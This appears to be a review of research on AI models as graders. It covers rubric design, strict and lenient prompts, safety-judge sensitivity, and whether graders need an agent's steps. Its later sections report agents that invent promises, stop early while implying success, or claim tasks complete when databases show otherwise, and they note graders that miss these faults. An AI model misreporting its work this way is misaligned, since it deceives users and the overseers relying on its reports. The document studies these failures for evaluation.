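The grading task was also easier than in *ShellBench*. Ning and colleagues gave the grader the user's profile and the intended details, so it could compare the booking with a known time and party size. When they regraded all the runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two graders agreed on 95.9% of criteria and 96.4% of task verdicts.

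People also disagree about individual criteria. For *sudo L7*, two software engineers marked the same 293 criteria and agreed on 85%. If their disagreements were independent, they would mark all six deciding criteria of a typical task the same way only 38% of the time, though they could still agree that an attempt failed. Three candidate graders agreed with the first engineer on 85% to 86% of criteria, about as often as the second engineer did.

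That comparison may make the graders look better than they are. When all three models gave the same mark, both engineers saw it before deciding, which could have pulled their answers toward the models' and toward each other's. The published results also leave out GPT-6 Sol, the grader used to produce the leaderboard.

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same level of agreement on criteria, but when asked which of two attempts was better, Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Fifteen pairs are too few to establish a real difference between the two models.

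### Nine judgements per criterion

Hamblin and colleagues try to reduce errors by grading each criterion nine times. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each grade it three times, giving a mark of 1, 0 or −1, and the median of the nine marks becomes its score. If two models give the same mark all six times, the third can't change the score.

They measured how consistent the judgements were, first with two labels (met or not met) and then with three, which separate a contradicted point from one the agent didn't mention:

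| Measure, over 39,698 criteria | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two judgements | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| All nine judgements agree | 85.8% | 81.5% |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. The third label makes the judgements slightly less consistent, but it makes it possible to penalise wrong claims. In about 1,700 cases, all nine agreed that the agent hadn't met the criterion but disagreed about whether it had contradicted the experts.

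Consistent judgements can still be wrong, so two people also marked 852 criteria. They agreed with each other on 89.6%. A single model judgement agreed with one person 91.3% of the time and with the other 88.5%. Taking the majority of all nine judgements raised these figures by only about one percentage point, to 92.4% and 89.7%. As with ToolBench's repeated votes, a majority vote does not remove errors that the judges share, and some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the two people.

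### When splitting improved the grading

Two studies directly compared grading by separate criteria with giving a single overall score. Both used models from 2024 and early 2025 that don't reason at length before answering, so the results may not hold for the newer graders above. They measured how closely the grader's scores matched people's, not how often it gave the right pass-or-fail verdict.

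In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as graders of 250 responses to written instructions. Experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its parts. The models did the same, answering the questions either in separate calls or all in one call. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement between the models and the experts with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of responses. A tau of 1 means the raters order every pair the same way, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

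| What the grader gave | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One overall score, after three worked examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no answers, separate calls | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no answers, one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Putting all the questions in one call greatly reduced agreement, because the graders answered "yes" far too often. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the cause is confirmation bias, in which an early impression of the response carries over to later questions. With separate calls, the share of "yes" answers was closer to the experts' share.

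The advantage of the overall score over separate calls is less certain. The two rows use different human labels, and if the yes-or-no rows compare individual answers, as the method suggests, their highest possible tau is lower because people's answers have only two values and many pairs are tied. Even a grader that scored every "yes" above every "no" would reach only about 0.71 if half the answers were "yes", and less with a more uneven mix. This doesn't affect the drop from separate calls to one call, because both rows use the same labels.

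The same study also covered student essays, which people had scored both overall and on qualities such as organization and word choice. One of the three essay tasks had a complicated overall rubric, and there GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on four of the five qualities than on the overall score. The other two tasks had simpler overall rubrics, and separate calls gave lower agreement on every quality. Huynh and colleagues conclude that splitting helps most when the original rubric is complex. Llama's results don't fit this conclusion, since its agreement on the complicated task was highest for the overall score.

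Adding worked examples and context to the separate essay prompts raised GPT-4o's agreement on every quality. It didn't reliably help with the yes-or-no questions, perhaps because those examples used different questions from those the grader had to answer.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five methods:

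- **Single rubric:** the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- **List of items:** the grader marks each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and the marks are added up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria, using artificial examples to set the weights.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimization:** software searches for wording that reduces errors on artificial examples.

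They tested these methods with five models on student essays, long biology answers (BioTAQ), agents' attempts to order DNA (TwistDNA), and responses to harmful requests (HarmBench). They measured error as the average distance from experts' scores as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.10 is a tenth of the scale.

Criteria decomposition was worse than the single rubric for all five models on both benchmarks where it was tested. On HarmBench, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235. The experts' judgement on that benchmark was nearly binary: whether the response carried out the harmful request. Partial credit for subcriteria may have produced middling scores where experts gave zero or full marks.

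Marking one item at a time had mixed results:

| Grader | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

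With the list of items, the three smaller models improved on BioTAQ and the two larger ones got slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. BioTAQ has only 48 answers, and most of these differences are within the margin of error, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's is large. On TwistDNA, every model did worse with the list, including the small ones.

The way experts graded may explain the difference. BioTAQ's expert rubric is a list of up to 22 facts worth a point each, so marking the items separately follows the experts' own procedure. For TwistDNA, experts used a single scale from 0 to 6 for how well the agent completed the order, and a sum of separate marks may not match an expert's view of the whole attempt.

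The other two methods seldom helped. Metaprompting raised the error on HarmBench to at least 0.436 for every model. With prompt optimization, four of the five models had the same error on TwistDNA, 0.188, which suggests that those graders gave nearly every run the same score.

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. The relevant evidence is the comparisons within each model, which favor the single rubric in most cases. Their headline result is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the comparison is with older or smaller models that also used it, so the result mainly shows that better models grade more accurately.

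The two studies appear to disagree about giving GPT-4o many criteria at once. The model did badly when it had to return a separate yes or no for each question in one reply, but well when it read all of BioTAQ's items and returned one total. The form of the reply may matter more than the number of criteria in the prompt. Like GPT-4o in the first case, the grader in *sudo L7* receives all of a task's criteria together and returns a mark for each, but it is a much newer model, has to cite evidence for every mark and can run the code to check.

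Splitting therefore helped most where each criterion was a definite fact, the experts had graded the same facts, and the model was too small to handle the whole list. It helped least where a model had generated the criteria for what was really one overall judgement. Most queries to agents fall between these two cases. For example, a grader can check separately whether the chosen restaurant is open that evening, but has to consider the whole answer to judge whether the note is useful.

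## Experiments on strict and lenient instructions, 2024 to 2026

The gap between FAC and SoPR scores doesn't isolate the effect of the leniency instruction, because other things changed with it. Several experiments since 2024 have given graders the same answers under different instructions, mostly with factual answers, safety checks or quality ratings.

### Four prompt lengths in 2024

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had an early generation of graders compare answers to 400 trivia questions with reference answers and reply "correct" or "incorrect". Individual people agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time, so the task left little room for dispute.

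The four prompts ranged from 45 to 301 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The two shortest only asked for a verdict, the third added guidelines, and the longest also added examples. GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters did about equally well under all four, improving slightly with more detail. Weaker graders agreed with people less as the instructions got longer, perhaps because they couldn't follow so many at once.

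Thakur and colleagues then replaced every answer with "Yes", with "Sure" or with a copy of the question. Most graders rejected the copied questions, but some, notably Llama 2 70B, passed many one-word replies. These graders may have mistakenly judged the reference answer in the prompt.

Even the best graders often accepted answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of these and Llama 3 70B only 23%, although GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. GPT-4 Turbo also rejected only 20% of a mixed group that included replies like "I do not know", but that group had at most 11 answers.

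### Sixty grader setups in October 2026

Vaugrante and Hagendorff repeated this kind of comparison with current models and much harder questions. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that covers many subjects. Ten reasoning models then graded the answers under three prompts and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 setups.

The minimal prompt contained little more than the task. The intermediate prompt added instructions and four examples, and the detailed prompt had a list of principles, a grading procedure and fourteen examples. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across setups.

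The leniency rate, the share of errors that are false passes, varied much more. It fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the detailed one. Multiplying these rates by the published error counts gives the number of errors of each kind, out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt:

| Prompt | False passes | False fails | Leniency rate | Accuracy | Error in the measured share of correct answers |
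|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | 96.6% | 2.1 points too high |
| Intermediate | 283 | 103 | 73.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 points too high |
| Detailed | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | 96.0% | 0.2 points too high |

The detailed prompt removed about a quarter of the false passes and tripled the false fails. It led to the most grading errors, but its benchmark score, the measured share of correct answers, was the most accurate because the false passes and false fails nearly canceled. Between the minimal and the detailed prompt, the leniency rate fell by 29 points, while the benchmark score fell by only 1.9 points.

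The choice of grader model mattered more. Averaged over all prompts, Gemini 3.7 Flash overestimated the share of correct answers by 5.6 points, and GPT-5.6 Terra underestimated it by 0.8 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favored answers from another Google model. Lowering reasoning effort had no significant effect on accuracy or leniency.

The experiment is a limited guide to grading task completion because every grader saw the verified answer and only had to decide whether two answers matched. *No Free Labels* (2025), a study of how reference answers affect graders, cites earlier work in which even unchecked, model-written references brought graders' verdicts closer to people's. Without a reference, the grader has more to decide, and the wording of its instructions could matter more.

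The three prompts also differed in much more than tone. The detailed prompt required every part of a multi-part answer to be right, and it required the grader to check the reasoning even when the final value matched. A grader that followed these rules correctly could reject answers that the minimal prompt would accept. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of strict rules from the effects of length, examples or a severe tone.

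When at least 90% of the 60 grader setups gave an answer the same verdict, that verdict became its correct label. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and nearly all agreed on another 124. People labeled the remaining 47. No setup could be wrong on the 429 unanimous answers, which raises the average accuracy. Average accuracy on the 47 answers that people labeled was 64.4%.

Some of the detailed prompt's extra false fails may therefore have been correct rejections. Of the 150 it added compared with the minimal prompt, about 125 were on the 124 near-agreement answers, where a "false fail" means only that a setup rejected an answer that nearly all the others accepted. The fall in false passes is better supported, because about 68 of the 81 that disappeared were on answers that people had resolved.

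### Why the leniency rate is not the false-pass rate

The false-pass rate is 1 − specificity, so it depends only on how a grader treats wrong answers. The leniency rate also depends on the false fails. It can fall because a grader makes fewer false passes or because it makes more false fails, and only the first protects a benchmark from bad answers. Both happened in this experiment. The table gives each grader's errors in 1,200 verdicts per prompt:

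| Grader | False passes, minimal → detailed | False fails, minimal → detailed | Leniency rate, minimal → detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 | 83% → 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 | 71% → 28% |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 → 4 | 9 → 25 | 64% → 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 → 30 | 12 → 10 | 74% → 75% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 | 97% → 97% |

With the detailed prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency rate fell by 54 points, although it passed slightly more wrong answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate hardly changed, but it passed 13 fewer wrong answers. Anyone choosing a prompt by leniency rate would wrongly conclude that the detailed prompt had fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro's grading and had not improved Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

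A leniency rate can also rest on very few errors. On the near-agreement answers, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was at 100% because all 27 of its errors were false passes. Three models were at 0%: GPT-5.6 Terra with 57 errors, gpt-oss 120b with 21, and GPT-5.5 with 5. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra therefore had the same rate, even though GPT-5.5 almost never disagreed with the other graders and GPT-5.6 Terra often rejected answers the rest accepted.

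The leniency rate also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong answers. If 80% of the answers are wrong, false passes are 4% of all verdicts and false fails 1%, so the leniency rate is 80%. If only 20% of the answers are wrong, the same grader has a leniency rate of 20%.

Thakur and colleagues used a measure that avoids this last problem. They assumed that a grader judges a share of the answers properly and marks the rest "correct" with some fixed probability, which they call its leniency bias. Under that assumption,

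leniency bias = false-pass rate / (false-pass rate + false-fail rate)

where the false-fail rate is 1 − sensitivity. This is also the true success rate at which a grader's overstatement turns into understatement. GPT-4's leniency bias was 0.69, so it would overstate any agent that truly succeeded less than 69% of the time. For Llama 2 70B the value was 0.99, which means it would overstate almost every agent.

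Neither leniency bias nor the leniency rate measures how often the grader errs. The estimates for GPT-4 imply a false-pass rate of about 9%, and those for Llama 2 70B imply about 34%.

### Strict and lenient policies for safety graders

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested strictness more closely in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using graders that check whether an agent behaved safely. They gave five models the same trajectories with a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy. Both versions covered the same six kinds of violation, such as fraud or sharing a user's data.

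The strict policy used terms like "must not" and "no exceptions", and the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly". For example, the strict policy treated sharing data as unsafe unless the user had authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, sharing was unsafe if the agent had clear evidence that the user hadn't authorized the recipient, or if the sharing caused significant harm. When in doubt, the grader was supposed to answer "unsafe" under the strict policy and lean toward "safe" under the lenient one.

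Each model graded 200 trajectories from the safety part of a benchmark called ASSEBench. People had labeled every trajectory in that part once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one:

| Grader | Verdicts changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Verdicts changed where both human labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 58.7% |
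| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 30.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 31.3% |

Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The share of trajectories graded safe therefore rose by between 32 and 70.5 percentage points, although the agents' actions were the same. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most capable of the five models but not the most stable.

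The last column shows that doubtful cases can't explain most of the changes in the models' verdicts. When people moved from the strict to the lenient standard, their labels changed on only about 10% of ASSEBench's trajectories. The models changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the trajectories where people's labels stayed the same. If those labels are right, a grader that changes its verdict on such a trajectory must be wrong under one of the two policies. The comparison isn't exact, because ASSEBench's human standards were different texts from these policies.

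Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three people checked that each rewrite was equivalent. To allow for random variation, they ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between runs, which was 0.7% to 6.8%. After that subtraction, the equivalent rewrites changed 7.6% of verdicts overall for Gemini 3 Flash and about 1% to 4% for the other three small models. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed no more than they did through random variation.

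Their abstract gives 9.1% as the largest effect of any one kind of rewrite, for moving exceptions to the start of the policy. Their results list a larger effect, 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash when the sentences were restructured. They conclude that graders react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength", but this overstates the result, because the real change in strictness altered at least three times as many verdicts as any cosmetic change in every model.

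One of the smaller tests examined tone by weakening the policy's obligations, for instance from "must not" to "should avoid", while leaving the rest largely unchanged. After the correction for random variation, this changed at most 6.1% of verdicts, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 fewer changed than on identical reruns. The lenient policy also used the softer verb, but it changed 70.5% of that model's verdicts. Most of the larger effect therefore probably came from the lenient policy's higher bar for a violation and its new default for doubtful cases. This is an inference, because the two tests started from different policies.

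Safety grading is more like task-completion grading than exam grading is. The grader reads an agent's trajectory, applies a written standard without a reference answer and chooses between two labels. An instruction to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases works like an instruction to pass doubtful answers. A leniency instruction for task completion should therefore raise the success rate and change few verdicts from solved to unsolved.

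The effect may not be the same size in task-completion grading as in safety grading. A new safety policy can change which verdict is right because the policy defines what counts as a violation, whereas a leniency instruction doesn't change whether the agent found the hotel and checked if it takes dogs. The query also gives the grader definite things to look for, which may make its verdicts more stable. But the safety results show that a case that looks clear to people can still be close to a grader's threshold.

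### Harsh words and strict rules

Three other experiments used strict, harsh or lenient prompts. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) examines models that award points on computer-science exams. A prompt labeled "strict" raised GLM-4 32B's average error on 570 answers from 2.85 points to 9.66, nearly all of it from marking too low. Gemma 3 27B's error rose from 4.32 to 11.55. With a prompt labeled "rigorous", which sounds about as severe, the errors stayed at 2.74 and 4.88.

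A prompt labeled "exacting" gave errors of 3.72 and 5.47, so the apparent severity of a label was a poor guide to how the prompt affected the marks.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an undated post from the University of Idaho, Overton tested the effect of the instructions' tone almost in isolation. GPT-OSS 120B rated explanations that four models had written for 400 texts in a sentiment-analysis task, scoring nine qualities, such as fluency and factuality, on a five-point scale. Overton then added three lines that told the grader to be an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", to respond as a harsh critic, and to review its ratings for harshness at the end.

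| Model that wrote the explanations | Average rating, original prompt | Average rating, harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 4.55 | 4.39 |
| GPT-OSS | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Command A | 4.53 | 4.39 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.52 | 4.34 |

The harsh lines added no new rule about what to penalise, but they lowered every model's average by 0.15 to 0.25 points. The original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so the effect might be larger with a neutral original prompt.

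Overton concludes that the harsh grader draws sharper distinctions. The gap between the best and worst averages grew from 0.03 to 0.10 points, but this doesn't show that the distinctions are right, because no person rated the explanations. GPT-OSS fell from a tie for first place to last entirely because its coherence rating dropped from 4.86 to 3.63. It was grading its own work, and the other three models lost at most 0.53 points on coherence. Without coherence, it would have come second under the harsh prompt. A bad interaction between the added lines and the coherence prompt is as plausible a cause of the drop as a hidden flaw in the explanations.

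*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, comes closest to testing an instruction to be lenient in pass-or-fail grading. The graders labeled solutions correct or incorrect under six personas, including "Lenient" and "Strict". The Lenient persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's performance by 10.2%, because the model began to accept wrong solutions whose reasoning looked plausible. This persona set rules as well as a tone, instructing the grader to give partial credit and not to penalise minor errors. With only two labels, a grader can give partial credit only by passing an answer that is partly wrong.

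The Strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's performance by 11.9% when the model could write up to 8,192 tokens, because the model reasoned its way from correct verdicts to wrong ones and marked good solutions as failures. With a limit of 10 tokens, the Strict persona had almost no effect. Personas barely changed the results of the best graders, which varied by 0.08% for Qwen3-14B and 0.55% for Phi-4.

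Those small ranges come from the 10-token setting, where the grader had no room to reconsider, so they may not hold for graders that reason first. An overall score can also hide a change in strictness, because a new threshold may correct about as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

The safety experiment suggests that rules about what to accept, what to penalise and what to do in doubt have larger effects than severe or gentle wording, although none of these studies compared the two directly. Tone can also do harm, as Overton's ratings show. In FAC's prompt, the capital letters in "DO NOT BE TOO HARSH" may matter less than the next sentence, which lowers the standard to a genuine attempt.

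### The same instruction can have opposite effects

A prompt that makes one grader stricter may make another more lenient. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine ways of prompting on four open models (Aya Expanse, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5). The models gave more than a million ratings from 1 to 5 to translations, summaries and other texts in 27 languages. Most of the texts were human-written references and stayed the same under every prompt.

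The grader model explained 8.7% of the variation in ratings, and the prompting method explained 1.2%. The interaction between them, or how much a method's effect depended on the model, explained 5.6%. Knowing the prompting method therefore helped little in predicting a rating unless the model was also known.

Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average rating by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Among the methods in the main comparison, this one produced Gemma 3's highest correlation with human ratings of African-language translations (0.455) and Aya Expanse's lowest (0.219).

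Gemma 3's gain partly reflects an unusually low starting point. With the plain prompt, it gave question-answering texts an average rating of only 2.29, although average ratings on that task were generally above 4.5. Almost any other method brought its ratings close to the usual level. Mehrabi and colleagues didn't test strict or lenient wording, and they used five-point ratings rather than solved-or-unsolved verdicts. Their result is still a reason to recheck a grading prompt before using it with a different model.

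When grading agents with the same WebJudge prompt, GPT-4o was too lenient and o4-mini too strict, so an instruction that corrects o4-mini's strictness could make GPT-4o even more lenient.

### A test of the leniency line

No experiment appears to have tested solved-or-unsolved grading of agents' work with and without an instruction to be lenient while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment would be inexpensive, because people would need to label the answers only once and the grader could then judge them under any number of prompts.

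The prompt would need at least five versions, since FAC combines a leniency line with a low standard:

| Version | Standard for "solved" | Added line |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sufficient to resolve every part of the query | None |
| B | Sufficient to resolve every part of the query | "Do not be too harsh" |
| C | Sufficient to resolve every part of the query | A neutral line of the same length |
| D | A genuine attempt at the query | None |
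| E | A genuine attempt at the query | "Do not be too harsh" |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of the line alone. Version C is necessary because irrelevant text can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review dates to their safety policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Comparing A with D would show the effect of the lower standard, and comparing D with E would show whether the line has any further effect when the standard is already low, as in FAC.

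Researchers should run each version of the instructions several times on several grader models, keeping the answers, labels and output format the same. The answers should come from more than one agent and include many borderline cases, such as partial answers, apologies followed by useful information, and reports that a search found nothing. Such a sample would exaggerate the effect on an ordinary benchmark, so the researchers would have to reweight the results to match the usual mix of answers.

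Detecting a shift doesn't take many answers, because each answer is graded both with and without the line. If the line moves 6% of verdicts from unsolved to solved and 1% the other way, about 220 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting the five-point rise in solved verdicts.

Finding out whether the new verdicts are better takes more answers. With 220 answers, only about 15 verdicts would change, too few to estimate what share of the newly passed answers people consider solved. With 1,000, about 70 would change, and the margin of error on that share would be about 12 points. If nearly all the changes go toward "solved", the line improves accuracy when people consider more than half of the changed answers solved, and mostly adds false passes when they consider fewer than half solved.

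### Short prompts or detailed ones

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort, since none of the more expensive alternatives made their graders more accurate. Detailed instructions also made the graders differ more from one another, which is a further reason to keep prompts short. The ten models' estimates of the share of correct answers differed by up to 5.4 points with the minimal prompt and up to 7.8 with the detailed one. The gap grew because DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra became much stricter while Gemini 3.7 Flash barely changed.

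This advice depends on having a reference answer. When the prompt includes the correct answer, "Is this response correct?" is a nearly complete instruction. But "Did the agent complete the task?" leaves open how to treat a missing part, an apology or a tool that failed. A minimal prompt leaves those decisions to the grader model, and they may change when the developer switches to a newer model.

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's own results, the detailed prompt helped on a more subjective task, rating how toxic sentences were on a seven-point scale. It reduced the ten models' average bias, measured against average human ratings, from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Much of that gain came from one confusing version of the scale that ran from −3 to 3, but without it the bias still fell from 0.14 to 0.11. For ratings of sentiment, on which people agreed more, the prompt made almost no difference. Judging whether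 an open-ended request was satisfied is probably more like rating toxicity than like matching an exam answer.

A reasonable compromise is a short prompt that gives rules for the cases people have already decided and leaves out general appeals to be harsh or kind. For the hotel query, it could specify that an answer about the hotel alone is unsolved, that an apology doesn't matter if the answer includes the information, and which label to give when the evidence is missing. The default for doubtful cases deserves the most care, since it may account for much of the large shift in the safety experiment.

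A rule can be dropped from the prompt if removing it changes no verdicts on a labeled sample that includes the cases it was meant to settle. If a rule mainly makes a grader fail work it had correctly passed, as the detailed prompt seems to have done with two of the ten models, the rule needs rewriting for that grader, even if it works well for others.

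## What the final answer does not show, 2026

The FAC developers left out the trajectory because they thought users need the answer and not the steps behind it. More recent experiments measured how much a grader misses without the trajectory, and whether including it solves the problem.

### The case for grading the answer alone

The argument is strongest when the user wants information. Someone who asks for a museum's opening hours receives only the answer, and whether the agent ran two searches or ten makes no difference to them. Grading against fixed expectations of how a run should go can also penalise a better solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected one.

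Final answers are also faster to grade. In Mohammadi's experiments, the same model took 3.5 seconds to grade a reply and 10.4 seconds to grade a full trajectory.

The argument for grading only the final answer is weaker when the user wants something done. A customer who asks for a refund needs the money, not just a message from the agent saying it was sent. Even a user who only has a question needs a true answer, and an invented one can look exactly the same.

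### Correct runs with one fault added

Mohammadi tested graders on a simulated support desk that handles refund requests:

1. A script handles each request correctly. It identifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies.
2. A program makes one change to the run and replays it, so the tools respond as they would after that change.
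3. The grader judges the faulty run and the correct run it came from, without knowing which is which.

The test set has 400 runs, of which 100 are correct and 300 have one of six faults, with 50 runs per fault. Nobody had to label them because the program inserted every fault.

The main grader was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024. In the first test it received only the request and the reply, and its prompt stated that the steps not being shown was no evidence of a fault.

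| Fault | Refund or escalation still correct? | Reply changed? | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No | 34% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product code | Yes | No | 34% |
| Issued a refund without checking eligibility | In half the runs | No | 74% |
| Refunded the wrong amount | No | No | 76% |
| Stopped before acting | No | Yes | 100% |
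| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes | 50% |

The grader flagged 34% to 76% of the runs for the four faults that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because its input for each run was identical to its input for the matching correct run. It flagged the correct runs just as often.

The flag rates differed because the agent was handling different kinds of requests. The grader flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct escalations in which the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. An agent can refund the wrong amount only when a refund is due, and the grader tended to flag replies to those requests even when they were correct.

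Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure called paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs that the grader flags minus the share of the matching correct runs that it flags. A value of 1 means that the grader flags every faulty run and no correct one. At 0, it flags both equally often.

The invented promises show how it works. Of the 50 pairs, the grader flagged both runs in 15, only the faulty run in 10, only the correct run in 2, and neither in 23. It therefore flagged 25 faulty runs and 17 correct ones:

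paired discrimination = (25 − 17) / 50 = (10 − 2) / 50 = +0.16

The 50% flag rate made the grader look much better than this, because most of the flags had nothing to do with the promise.

On matched runs, paired discrimination equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. The measured difference between two agents is the true difference multiplied by this number. If paired discrimination is zero, an agent that made the fault every time would get the same success rate as one that never made it.

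A grader can have a high flag rate and still be useless. Llama 3.1 8B, which saw every step, flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. Flag rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the flag rates for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

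### What the grader sees and what it is asked

When Qwen2.5 14B saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But both its evidence and its instructions had changed. To separate the two, Mohammadi tested all four combinations in one session, with 141 correct runs:

| Grader sees | Grader's task | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Invented promises | Early stops |
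|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.78 |
| Reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.18 | +0.80 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.26 | +0.94 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.18 | +0.88 |

The grader needed to see the agent's steps to detect any fault that left the reply unchanged, and its instructions also affected how many of these faults it reported. When asked only about the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had issued without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated look-ups.

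For a solved-or-unsolved verdict, a paired discrimination of +0.69 may be closer to what a developer wants than +1.00. Every unchanged-reply fault that this grader missed still led to the correct refund or escalation. On the 75 unchanged-reply faults that led to a wrong refund, its paired discrimination was +1.00. The grading prompt should specify whether a correct refund counts as solved when the agent never read the policy, because that depends on the definition of success.

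Those 75 runs may have been unusually easy to grade because the program left the original reply in place. The reply gave the correct amount although the agent had refunded more, so the grader could notice the contradiction. But the grader also caught 25 unchecked full-price refunds without such a contradiction.

Seeing the steps didn't make the grader check the reply. In the original step-checking test, it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. The program had used one of four sentences for each promise. The grader flagged all 8 replies that promised a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that mentioned a replacement, a cancelled subscription or a courier.

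One of the replies the grader missed ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the trajectory. The grader's prompt included the rule that a reply may assert only what the tool results support. The grader went through the six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported 0.92 confidence in its verdict. Taking a majority of three verdicts didn't help, because in most of the missed cases none of the three had flagged the unsupported claim.

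This test used one small model in one simulated environment, and a stronger grader might catch the promises. But real agents can also fail in ways harder to spot than inserted faults. When Qwen2.5 14B acted as the agent on 60 requests, automatic checks found 13 failures, and the agent had stopped early in all of them. The step-checking grader flagged only 6. In the 7 it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that read as if it had resolved the request.

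### When the agent claims success

Advani uses the term "false success" for this kind of failure, in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the database contradicts the claim. Eight models made 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, and 1,730 of these ended with a database that differed from the expected one. Advani sorted these failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. The agent claimed success in 616 (36%) and admitted that it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a person in 753 (44%). The rest were unclear. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

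Five models from 2024 and 2025 then graded about 300 runs, split roughly equally between real successes, false successes and honest failures. Each model gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani combined into a failure score.

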